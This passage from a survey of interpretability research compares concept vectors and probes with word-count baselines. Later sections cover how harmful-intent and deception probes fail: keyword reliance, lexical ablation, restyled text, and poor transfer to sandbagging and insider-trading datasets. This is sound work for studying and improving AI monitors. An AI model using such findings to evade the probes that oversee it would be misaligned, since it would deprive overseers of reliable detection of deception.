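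Activations and word statistics could also reach similar overall scores while getting different texts right. Gangloff therefore sorted the texts into 20 equal groups by their word-statistics score for a concept and measured how well the activations separate the concept's texts from the others within each group. The activations scored 0.59 to 0.64 at the last token and 0.76 to 0.80 when averaged over tokens, all above chance. Words could still explain these results, because the groups are too broad to hold word statistics constant. The test covered 136 concepts, so each group holds about as many texts as seven concepts do, and word statistics still scored 0.86 within the groups.

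### Which concept includes which

Word counts separate topics well. Mathematics also offers harder tests, because definitions fix how its concepts are related. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff collected such facts in an *inclusion graph*, whose arrows lead from each structure to the next more general ones. The graph gives the number of steps between any two structures, which is the same in both directions. It also shows whether one includes the other, which depends on the direction.

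To measure how much of the graph the concept vectors preserve, Gangloff divided, for example, the average score of the field texts on the ring vector by the average score of the ring texts. A ratio of 1 means the field texts score as high as the ring texts, and 0 means they score like an average text.

The ratio falls steadily with distance. It averages 0.72 to 0.85 between a structure and its direct parent, and 0.52 to 0.59 two steps away. If the vectors also preserved inclusion, a structure's texts would score higher on a structure that includes it than on an unrelated one at the same distance. Among 97 structures, this was true in 49% to 55% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer. The ratio should also be higher from field to ring, for example, than from ring to field. It was higher in the expected direction for 54% to 59% of 520 pairs. Every confidence interval includes 50%,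 the chance level.

Word statistics gave the same fall with distance, and scored 50% and 47% on the two tests of inclusion. Gangloff then removed what the words explain by *residualization*. This means fitting a line that predicts the model's ratio for each pair from the word-based ratio, and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted ratios. These differences no longer fell with distance, except at one early layer of the largest model, where the words had explained almost nothing. The tests of inclusion stayed at chance. Almost everything the concept vectors preserved of the graph was therefore available from the words.

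The negative result on inclusion is less firm. In one of the 7B models, the interval for the first test runs from 43% to 66%, so a modest effect is possible. In the same model, the average ratio at three, four and five steps was somewhat higher for including structures than for unrelated ones (0.42 against 0.37 at three steps). But the tests were also near chance when Gangloff replaced the generated texts with Wikipedia articles.

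Word statistics even did better than the concept vectors on a test of definitions. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a division ring adds a similar requirement to a ring. If the vectors reflected these definitions, the step from monoid to group would point in roughly the same direction as the step from ring to division ring. Among 21 such steps, those that add the same requirement had an average cosine with each other of only 0.03 to 0.06 for the concept vectors, compared with 0.17 for word statistics.

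### Where activations beat the words

The answers to some questions about a text are not in its words. The integers are an abelian group, which means the order of addition doesn't matter. S₃, the set of rearrangements of three objects, is a group but not an abelian one, and Gangloff calls such a case a near miss. Gangloff generated 2,604 statements from templates, half of them with "not", and trained a probe to predict from the last token whether a statement is true. For each structure, Gangloff trained the probe only on statements about the other structures.

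On a test limited to near misses and genuine members, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. The same probe on word counts scored 0.58 when the object was new and 0.20 when the structure was new. The 0.20 is far below chance, probably because of the word "not". Most pairings of an object and a structure in the data are false, so a statement with "not" is usually true. The test leaves out most of the false pairings, so a statement with "not" is usually false there.

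The probe separated true from false statements about a single object with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.72 for word statistics, so it was not just detecting which objects belong to many structures. When Gangloff averaged out the structure information and trained a new probe on the result, the AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43. The original probe must therefore use the combination of object and structure.

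The activations clearly outperform the text-only baselines here, since judging these statements requires mathematical knowledge. But the probe detects truth in a form common to all the structures, so it is not a concept vector for "abelian group". The ordinary concept vectors were no better than word statistics at separating a structure's members from other objects (0.44 to 0.67, against 0.61 to 0.64). On the vector for "abelian group", texts about S₃, which is not abelian, scored higher than texts about the integers, which are. On the field vector, the statement that the integers are not a field scored about the same as the statement that they are.

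Gangloff's explanation is that S₃ is the standard first example of a non-commutative group, so texts about it discuss commutativity. The vector tracks what a text is about. For emotions, a text's topic is hard to distinguish from the presence of the concept, because a text about anger is usually also angry.

A difference of means can do better if it is computed from other texts. Gangloff asked questions such as "Is x a field? Answer yes or no" about 77 objects, and recorded the activation at the end of the object's name, before the name of the structure appears. Subtracting the average activation for non-members from the average for members gave a vector that identified members among new objects with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. The ordinary concept vectors scored between 0.44 and 0.52 at the same position. A word count has little information to use here, because the only text up to that position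 is the question's opening and the object's name.

The new vector also worked on texts about the objects, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. On those texts, though, it got at most two of six close comparisons right, where a close comparison is one such as the integers against S₃. It may therefore track broad types, such as number systems, more than the exact definition. It also had an advantage over the ordinary vector because Gangloff used the correct answers to build it. A word-based vector built with the same answers would have been a fairer comparison on these texts.

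### What remains after the name is gone

A text that never names a concept can still contain other words associated with it. Gangloff also applied the concept vectors for techniques to 360 chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For techniques that a chain used but never named, the vectors had a detection AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75. Word statistics reached 0.70 to 0.73, because a proof by induction contains phrases such as "base case" even without the word "induction". After Gangloff regressed out the word statistics, the vectors did no better than chance at distinguishing the techniques used on problems from the same field.

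Scherbakov and colleagues' matched stories have a similar problem because they share a setup and characters but not their words. In the English stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. For each of their 1,036 pairs, they computed a difference of means from TF-IDF weights and tested it on new stories. The median AUROC was 0.986, and removing 107 common function words lowered it only to 0.984. The activation vectors did about equally well, so separating the English stories is not evidence that they capture more than word choice. The TF-IDF vectors did worst on pairs whose two sides share a vocabulary, such as egoism and altruism (0.719) or truthfulness and lying (0.834).

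To test whether the vectors depend on a few words, they chose ten pairs and found the 30 words that most strongly mark each side. They replaced all 60 with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place" and rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3 8B. The table shows five of the ten pairs. The control column gives the cosine after they replaced 60 other words.

| Concept | AUROC from words alone | Cosine after masking marker words | Control |
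|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| AI as co-author | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Eight of the ten cosines were at least 0.94. If masking removes a component perpendicular to everything else in the vector, the square of the cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that remains. That share is 92% for a cosine of 0.96, 83% for 0.91, and 61% for 0.78. Most of these vectors don't depend on a handful of words, although the one for "utilitarian push" lost a good deal. The control words were probably rarer than the marker words, in which case some of the difference between the two columns reflects only how much text changed.

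Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture the underlying concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary. But a vector could combine many weaker word cues, and the 60 masked words are a small part of the vocabulary of 400 stories. Masking "apologize" does not mask "apologized" unless that form is also on the list. The model can also often infer a masked word from the rest of the sentence, so the activations may still encode it.

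A text-only baseline on the masked stories would help settle this. If word counts still separated the two sides with an AUROC of 0.95, the masked vectors could largely reflect vocabulary. If the word-count AUROC fell to 0.6 while the activation vectors remained accurate, that would be strong evidence that the vectors capture more than vocabulary.

Another of their results suggests that words do contribute to the vectors. They divided each pair's stories into four sets, built a vector from each set, and measured how well the four vectors agreed. The vectors agreed more when word frequencies differed more between the two sides, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in all three models. This would make sense if word differences are part of the vector, because larger differences stand out more from the noise in any one set of stories. But some concepts may also be further from their opposites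 in both meaning and vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation. The concepts' names don't explain it, since in the median pair no story contains the name of its own side.

They also examined 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3 8B to find out which words the readout follows. The readout's correlation with whether the current word marks one side or the other fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 by the last. At layer 22, the readout had a correlation of 0.44 with the marker words that came before the token. A vector that no longer follows the current word may therefore still follow the words before it.

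### When residualization removes too much

Masking can remove too little and residualization too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that models represent different types of reasoning separately. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation), and gave them to Qwen3 14B. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

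Each type of reasoning comes from only one benchmark, so the probe might have learned to recognise the benchmark. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%, necessarily, because the two sets of labels are equivalent. The abduction questions offer two answers and the others four, but this difference can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the two benchmarks with four answers were also almost perfectly separable from each other.

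Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction from the activation. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the separation was due entirely to format.

The fall to chance is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that the average activation is (3, 1) for deduction, (1, 2) for induction and (0, 5) for abduction. A regression that includes the benchmark can predict these averages, and subtracting its predictions leaves an average of (0, 0) for every type. A linear probe can then barely separate the types, whether the averages differed because of format, topic or reasoning. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly.

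Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark among the variables they regress out can remove real signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but did not run that test. Their study still shows that the original 100% was not evidence for separate representations of different types of reasoning. To get such evidence, a researcher would need to compare several types of reasoning within one benchmark, with the same format and similar topics.

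Gangloff's regression is less extreme because word statistics are not equivalent to the labels, but it can still remove part of the concept. If angry texts contain more anger words, regressing out the words also removes the part of the anger readout that correlates with them. A signal that remains after the regression is good evidence of something beyond the words, but one that disappears may have been lexical, conceptual or both.

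Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model with the difference between the averages for two types of reasoning. The model then solved 40.0% of at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered with random directions of the same length. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 problems, the difference is about one more correct answer, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

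### Removing trigger words from harmful requests

Word cues are also a practical problem for probes that detect malicious requests. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of such probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after lexical ablation, the removal of highly predictive words. The drop appeared in several models, and the paper concludes that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters.

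At an AUROC below 0.10, a harmless request scores higher than a malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing the scores would give a detector with an AUROC above 0.90. The ablated requests must therefore still differ in some way that the probe picks up. If ablation had only removed information, the AUROC would have fallen towards 0.5. The ranking could reverse if, for example, malicious requests scored 3 and harmless ones 1, and removing the trigger words took 4 points off only the malicious requests, leaving them at −1.

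Such a probe depends heavily on the removed words, but the activations may still contain other information about intent. A new probe trained on the ablated requests would be a better test of that, provided that the ablation did not make the malicious ones recognizable, for instance by leaving more gaps in them.

The paper also tests malicious and harmless requests that share the same vocabulary, which avoids deleting anything. An example would be a question about how to remove malware and one about how to spread it. Ordinary probes had weaknesses on these pairs too. Contrastive Intent Probing trains on such pairs so that the words no longer predict the label, and it did substantially better on them in a pilot study. In the earlier formula for a difference of means, the pairs bring the word difference close to zero.

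*False Sense of Security* similarly concludes from controlled experiments that malicious-input probes learn trigger words and instruction patterns. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a consequence for monitors that score text as it arrives, which often raise false alarms when professionals use sensitive biological terms. The paper's remedy is to train the probe to raise an alarm only when several parts of the text provide evidence. This should reduce the effect of an isolated term, but it may not prevent false alarms on a legitimate article about a pathogen, which contains such terms throughout.

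The same paper found that probes still worked on models fine-tuned with ciphers that replace individual characters, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the specific letters in the text, but it could still depend on the words, because a model that has learned to read a cipher may convert the text back into its usual representation of those words.

### Random labels as a control

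A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training words. In a part-of-speech task, "table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without any general information about nouns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in 2019 with *control tasks*. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

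Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used control tasks to study when models learn a concept. They trained probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, at 19 points during the training of two small Pythia models. Each probe defines a small set of directions. They then measured how much the model's error in predicting the next word depends on these directions:

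E = log₂(share / (k / d))

The gradient describes how the error responds to small changes in the activation, and the share is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies along the probe's directions. For a probe with k directions in d dimensions, the share expected from random directions is k/d. Their measure, *Concept Energy*, is E for the real task minus E for the control task.

For example, 10 random directions out of 1,000 would account for 1% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's directions account for 4%, its E is 2. If the control probe's directions account for 2%, its E is 1, and the Concept Energy, which is the difference, is also 1. Without the control, all of the real probe's E would seem to come from the concept, although directions that only identify words account for half of it.

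In the larger model, 90% of the measurements from training step 64 onwards were positive, compared with 59% of those from the first 32 steps. Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. So the error usually became sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept became much easier to decode.

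Control tasks can expose a probe that memorises words, but not one that relies on word cues that carry over to new texts. If a model's activations for "furious", "livid" and "rage" are close together, a probe can learn to label them as anger much more easily than it can learn random labels. The probe's selectivity would be high even if it did not respond to an angry story without such words.

A similar control for concept vectors is to build them from random sets of texts. Gangloff made 20 such pseudo-concepts from 90 texts each. Their vectors had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers, the same as the vectors for real concepts. This gradual change in direction is therefore a general property of the model's activations and doesn't show how the model develops a particular concept.

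Controls are also needed when researchers choose the best of many layers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) concerns a competition to predict whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem survives changes to the problem. The organisers' own probe had a reported accuracy of 58.4%, but its accuracy averaged 50.1% across all layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen using separate data.

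Ishraq and colleagues built a different probe, which predicts how long a model will reason about a problem and treats easier problems as more robust. It was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, while a baseline using only problem length was right in 24. A TF-IDF baseline, which uses only the problem's words, ranked these cases almost as well as the probe, so the 34 cases alone would not have shown a clear difference between the two. On the 497 unlabelled problems, however, TF-IDF was much worse than the probe at predicting the difficulty of problems left out of training.

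### Descriptions of activations

Instead of using a concept vector, some researchers give an activation from one model, the target, to a second model, the verbalizer, which describes it in words or answers questions about it. If the verbalizer describes a user as angry, that description may reflect an inference by the target, or only traces of the user's words that remain in the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses an input-only baseline to test whether a verbalizer's descriptions of a target model's activations add information beyond the input text. In this baseline, the verbalizer receives the original text and the same question, but no activation. If the question requires information that only the target model has, the verbalizer should do worse without the activation. On some tasks used to evaluate these methods, the descriptions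 appeared to add nothing to what the verbalizer could get from the text.

As with word counts, this does not show that the activations contain nothing more. Any capable model can read a story and name the emotion in it, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the information came from the text or the activations. Finding out would take a question whose answer depends on the model being studied, such as which of two replies it is about to give, or what it believes about a fictional person who appears only in its training data.

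The choice of verbalizer also matters, because a verbalizer that is the same model as the target has the same knowledge and may supply an answer that the activation does not contain. The paper therefore also tests Ministral, a model from another family, after training it to interpret activations from Llama 3. This test is stricter, but its results were inconclusive, and the paper calls for more work before such descriptions can be used to identify knowledge that one model has and another lacks.

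## Transfer to new formats, languages and datasets

Another test is to build the vector on one kind of text and try it on text with different words or a different format. A vector that depends on English words should fail on Chinese stories, and one that depends on the layout of multiple-choice questions should fail on free-form questions. If the vector still works, it didn't depend on the features that changed, though it may depend on those that stayed the same.

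| What changes | Shortcuts that should fail | Shortcuts that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English words and spellings | Translated keywords, topics, text length |
| Question format | Answer letters, brackets, layout | Keywords, topics |
| Genre or writer | Stock phrases, style | Keywords, recurring plots |
| Dataset | Quirks of one collection | Anything both collections share, such as an instruction to lie |

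Translation is a weaker test than it looks, because a multilingual model can give a word and its translation similar activations. For example, Han and colleagues' prompted value vectors also favoured the Russian word for "success". So a vector that tracks the word "sorry" might work in Spanish without representing the admission of an error. A vector that tracks only a text's topic could transfer even more easily, because translation keeps the topic the same.

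Failure to transfer is also ambiguous. The vector may have relied on something that changed, or the same label may mean different things in the two datasets. For example, "deception" can mean playing a liar in a story or hiding an ability in a test.

### Function vectors and changes of format

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never names the relation. A *function vector* is taken from such prompts and makes the model carry out the task when added to its activations. Researchers have often treated function vectors as representations of the relation itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and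 multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, through four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads, choosing the heads differently for each. For function vectors, they chose heads that affect the answer. They broke the relation in a prompt by changing the inputs of its examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". Then they replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If it rose from 10% to 25%, the head would score 0.15. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest average scores.

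For the other kind, Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, regardless of format. They computed the cosine between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlated these cosines with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others. A head scores well if its output for an English antonym prompt is more similar to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for an English plural prompt. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a Concept Vector. The abbreviation CV helps distinguish it from ordinary concept vectors, which are differences of means.

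The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any model, and their top 20 shared at most four. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine between vectors from the same type of format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for CVs, so CVs also retain some information about format.

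Each prompt in the steering test was ambiguous: it gave three examples of one relation, then two of translation from English to French, and then a new word. Models tend to continue with the translation, so the test tried to steer them back to the first relation. In one prompt, the first relation was antonyms and the new word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the continuations whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the antonym vector came from each format.

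| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | CV |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two words for sweet. The function vector thus carried both the relation and the language of its source prompts, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried a tendency to open a bracket. Across relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. CVs had smaller effects that depended less on the source format, and they had very little effect in prompts without examples.

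This is good evidence that a vector can steer well and still contain a lot of information about format, but weaker evidence that CVs represent relations abstractly. Opiełka and colleagues chose the CV heads for their consistency across the same three formats they later compared, so none of the formats was new. The ambiguous prompts also contain three examples of the target relation. A CV may only need to select which of two patterns the model continues, which would explain why it does so little when the prompt has no examples.

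### New templates and the logit lens

Function vectors transfer much better across smaller changes of format. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of big is" and "antonym(big) =". Its function vectors are differences of means between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were as accurate on other templates as on their own, at 74%. On other templates, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% for the past tense and from 83% to 66% for translation into Spanish. Transfer between templates of different styles, such as questions and formulas, was no worse than transfer within a style.

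However, every template contains a keyword for its task. Since the correct and incorrect examples use the same template, subtraction should remove most of the keyword's direct contribution to the vector. But the keyword also appears in the test prompt, where it identifies the task, so the vector may only have to make the model act on it. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well without examples. The expected output also always starts with the answer in these templates, whereas in Opiełka and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts it starts with a bracket.

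Nadaf also used the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into word scores, to see whether the correct answer was visible before steering. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering was more than 10% accurate even though the lens did not rank the correct word in its top ten for more than 10% of examples at any layer. Applying the lens to the vectors themselves gave incoherent lists of words, even when the vectors steered with over 90% accuracy. This suggests that the vectors don't simply push the model towards particular answers, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that one antonym vector works for many words.

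This result doesn't show that the vectors contain no information about words. They worked best in layers 2 to 8, and the lens skips all the later layers that could turn such a vector into a word. The comparison with steering is also uneven, because the lens tests only the next token, while Nadaf accepted an answer that appeared anywhere in a short continuation. A model that begins "The antonym is" could pass Nadaf's test but would fail the lens test.

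The angle between two function vectors poorly predicted transfer. Across the six models, the correlation between the cosine of two templates' vectors and their transfer accuracy ranged from −0.20 to 0.13. After controlling for task, the cosine explained at most about 1% more of the variation in accuracy.

### Unseen languages, genres and writers

Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar gap between direction and performance in their story vectors. For each concept, they left out all the stories in one language, built the vector from the other four languages, and tested it on the omitted stories. They did the same for each of the ten genres and each of the two language models that wrote the stories. They also built a vector from the omitted stories alone and compared its direction with that of the first vector. The ranges below cover the medians for three models.

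| What they left out | AUROC on the omitted stories | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Changing the writing model affects the direction most. Sampling noise can't explain this, because each writing model produced 500 stories per side, and with that many the vector barely depends on the sample. Each writing model must therefore express the concepts differently, and the vectors pick up some of these differences in style. A researcher who used only one writing model would get a very stable direction that partly reflected that model's style.

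Classification can survive such a change because it depends only on how far apart the two sides are along the vector. Let v be the old vector and Δ the difference of means in the new stories. The gap between the average scores is

gap = (Δ · v) / ‖v‖ = ‖Δ‖ cos(Δ, v)

With a cosine of 0.87, the old vector keeps 87% of the gap that the new stories' own vector would give. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for a concept, the second for a habit of one writer and the third for a habit of the other. The two writers' vectors might be (1, 0.39, 0) and (1, 0, 0.39), which have a cosine of 0.87. On the second writer's stories, the gap is 1.07 along that writer's own vector and 0.93 along the first writer's. If the scores on each side follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC exceeds 0.999 in both cases, which is too close to 1 for the 13% loss to be visible.

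When Scherbakov and colleagues gave both vectors the same number of training stories, their median AUROCs differed by at most 0.002. The part the vectors share is therefore enough for classification, but the test doesn't show what that part represents. The first number in the example could stand for the concept or for a set of keywords that both writers use. The vectors also work in Chinese, so they can't be responding only to English words. They could still be responding to translated keywords or recurring plots, since the same one-sentence description of a concept guides the stories in every language, genre and writer's collection. Translating the omitted stories into English and testing how well word counts classify them would be a useful control.

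### From definitions to events

Moving from abstract to concrete text removes more of the shared vocabulary. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, such as courage and curiosity, on general statements about each value, then tested them on descriptions of events. One describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, without using the word "curiosity". Across six open models, the probes reliably detected the same values in the events and in the reasons that models gave for decisions.

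This is more surprising given how the probe was trained. GPT-4o scored each token of the general statements from 0 to 6 for relevance, and the probe learned to predict these scores. In one sentence about courage, "courage" scored 6, "enables" scored 2 and "This" scored 0. A probe trained this way would be expected to detect particular words, so if it still responds to the diary story, it must have learned something broader.

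The probes could be responding to a wider set of related words. On a test sentence, the courage probe gave high scores to "bravery" and "heroic" as well as "courage". A story about a search for treasure may contain many words that the model associates with curiosity, which would raise the story's average score across tokens. Some events also came from news articles and Wikipedia, where the writer may have named the value. The diary example is a good test item, but separate results for events without related words would be more convincing than the average over all events.

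Steering with the same probes changed the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions, but not their judgements about abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. Another possibility is that the models were already nearly certain about the descriptions, because a sentence about courage is plainly about courage, whereas the researchers limited the test on events to cases where the model was less certain.

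### Deception probes on other datasets

Transfer between deception datasets has been much less successful. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions and on role-played lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 with Llama 3.3 70B. Their collections of answers on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) gave very different results in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the collection they were trained on, but 0.468 over 30 tests on a different collection, slightly worse than guessing.

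These figures don't overturn the result for the 70B model, because the small models only read answers that the large model had written and were not deceiving anyone themselves. But the figures show that a good score on one collection can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. The formula for the gap shows how the ranking could reverse even if a probe detects deception. Suppose lies are longer than honest answers in one collection and shorter in the other. If the first number stands for deception and the second for length, the old vector might be (1, 2) and the new difference (1, −2). Their dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so the ranking reverses even though the deception component is positive in both vectors.

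The difference in format could explain the poor transfer, since the role-play answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. A follow-up with Llama 3.2 3B replaced each sandbagging answer with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected option. The AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averages over the whole answer, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 for one that averages over the last four tokens. The change therefore did not consistently improve transfer, and it also removed the reasoning that made the original answers deceptive.

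Another problem with the sandbagging collection is that a question's source benchmark alone predicts its label with an AUROC of 0.946 in the 912 examples used for the follow-up. A probe could therefore do very well within this collection by recognising the subject of the question. That may be why even a model with 1 billion parameters supported almost perfect detection there.

Natarajan and colleagues describe a related weakness in earlier classifiers built on the method of Zou and colleagues. The classifiers detected most deception but also raised many false alarms, and they seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

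Some directions transfer better than others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* splits activations into principal components, the main directions in which they vary. It then uses a language model to judge whether the contrast between the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component would apply to deception elsewhere. Training a probe on only the most promising components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable choice of components on insider trading, and 25% on sandbagging. The components that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the training data. This supports the idea that the activations contain a more general signal, which a probe trained on one dataset tends to miss.

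*Rift* (2026) reports better transfer, even between different models. It describes each activation by its cosine similarities with 48 shared anchor examples, so a detector built on Qwen can be applied to models whose activations have a different number of dimensions. Within one model family, detectors transferred between prompt formats with a mean AUROC of 0.873. Detectors still transferred between languages when honest and deceptive prompts had the same length.

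That length control matters because the prompts that asked for lies were longer, and a longer prompt tends to stay longer in translation. When filler text made the honest prompts equally long, transfer between Qwen 2.5 and SmolLM2, a small open model, still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to or from Phi-3, another small model, collapsed or reversed, so some of the apparent agreement between models had come from prompt structure.

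### Changing the style and varying the training

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, changing the style of the text but keeping the rest of the task the same. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but did much worse on eight restyled versions, which included pirate talk, Shakespearean English and slang. According to a summary of the paper, the average AUROC across the eight styles was 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model.

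Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary text and four of the styles. On the other four styles, their average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model, so the larger model still contained the signal. Its first probe had relied on features that separated honest from deceptive answers only in ordinary prose, and training on several styles made those features less useful.

However, the probes may detect an instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it, rather than deception itself. The honest and deceptive answers came from system prompts that told the model to answer truthfully or falsely, and restyling doesn't remove that difference. According to the summary, the model answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, and this did not affect the AUROC. Lies that no prompt requested would be a better test of whether the probes detect deception.

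Kumar also concludes that no single direction encodes deception, because a probe restricted to the first principal component reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components recovered most of the signal. This doesn't follow, because the first principal component need not be the direction that best separates the classes. The ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it reached 0.998. The failures to transfer between different kinds of deception are better evidence against one universal direction, since Kumar found that they persisted when the probe read a more suitable layer.

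### Sentence form and content

A vector can also fail to transfer between what a model reports about itself and what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built vectors for risk-taking from four kinds of source and used them to steer four models. They measured behaviour with two games. In one, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry a large penalty. In the other, it chooses how far to inflate a balloon that may burst. They also gave the models a questionnaire about risky activities and a general personality questionnaire that never mentions risk.

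The table gives median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects that random vectors produce. Kocielnik and colleagues count an effect in a single test only if it exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Games | Personality questionnaire | Risk questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 | 33.4 |
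| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 (both together) | |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Vectors from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on the games, but kept only 7% of that effect when the game changed. This may be because Kocielnik and colleagues built them by contrasting card layouts on which the model would turn over many cards with layouts on which it would turn over few. The first group presumably offers better odds, so the vector may make the model treat the odds as good, which would not help in the balloon game.

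The instruction vectors seem to transfer to everything, but much of their effect on the games comes from a word cue. "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to choose a large number as well as to take a risk. To isolate such cues, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control vectors from contrasts such as "Always choose a large number" and "Always choose a small number". After they projected these out of the instruction vectors, 32% of the effect on the games remained, compared with 74% for vectors built from the model's own choices. The 32% may be too low, because taking a risk in this game partly means choosing many cards. Even so, in all four models, one of the instruction vectors was closer to the control vector for "Always turn over many cards" than to the vector for the other risk instruction.

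For the questionnaires, the form of the source matters more than whether it mentions risk. Personality profiles that never mention risk shifted answers to the risk questionnaire at least as much as descriptions of gamblers and skydivers did, although Kocielnik and colleagues caution that averages across models are least reliable for this questionnaire. Both sources describe a kind of person, as the questionnaires do, and neither had a clear overall effect on the games. When everything the descriptions of risk-takers shared with the profiles and the instructions was removed, they kept only 7% of their effect on the questionnaires, so little of that effect was specific to their account of risk.

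A shared phrase doesn't seem to explain this result. Many of the descriptions begin "Act as if you're someone who", and the personality questionnaire uses "I see myself as someone who". If this phrase caused the effect, removing it from the descriptions should have changed the results on that questionnaire more than on the other, but the two changed together. The cause could be that the descriptions and the questionnaire both describe a person. It could also be a real link between the traits, because outgoing and impulsive people do tend to take more risks, and a model may have learned that link without relying on the word "risk".

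## Steering experiments: does the vector write the concept or its name?

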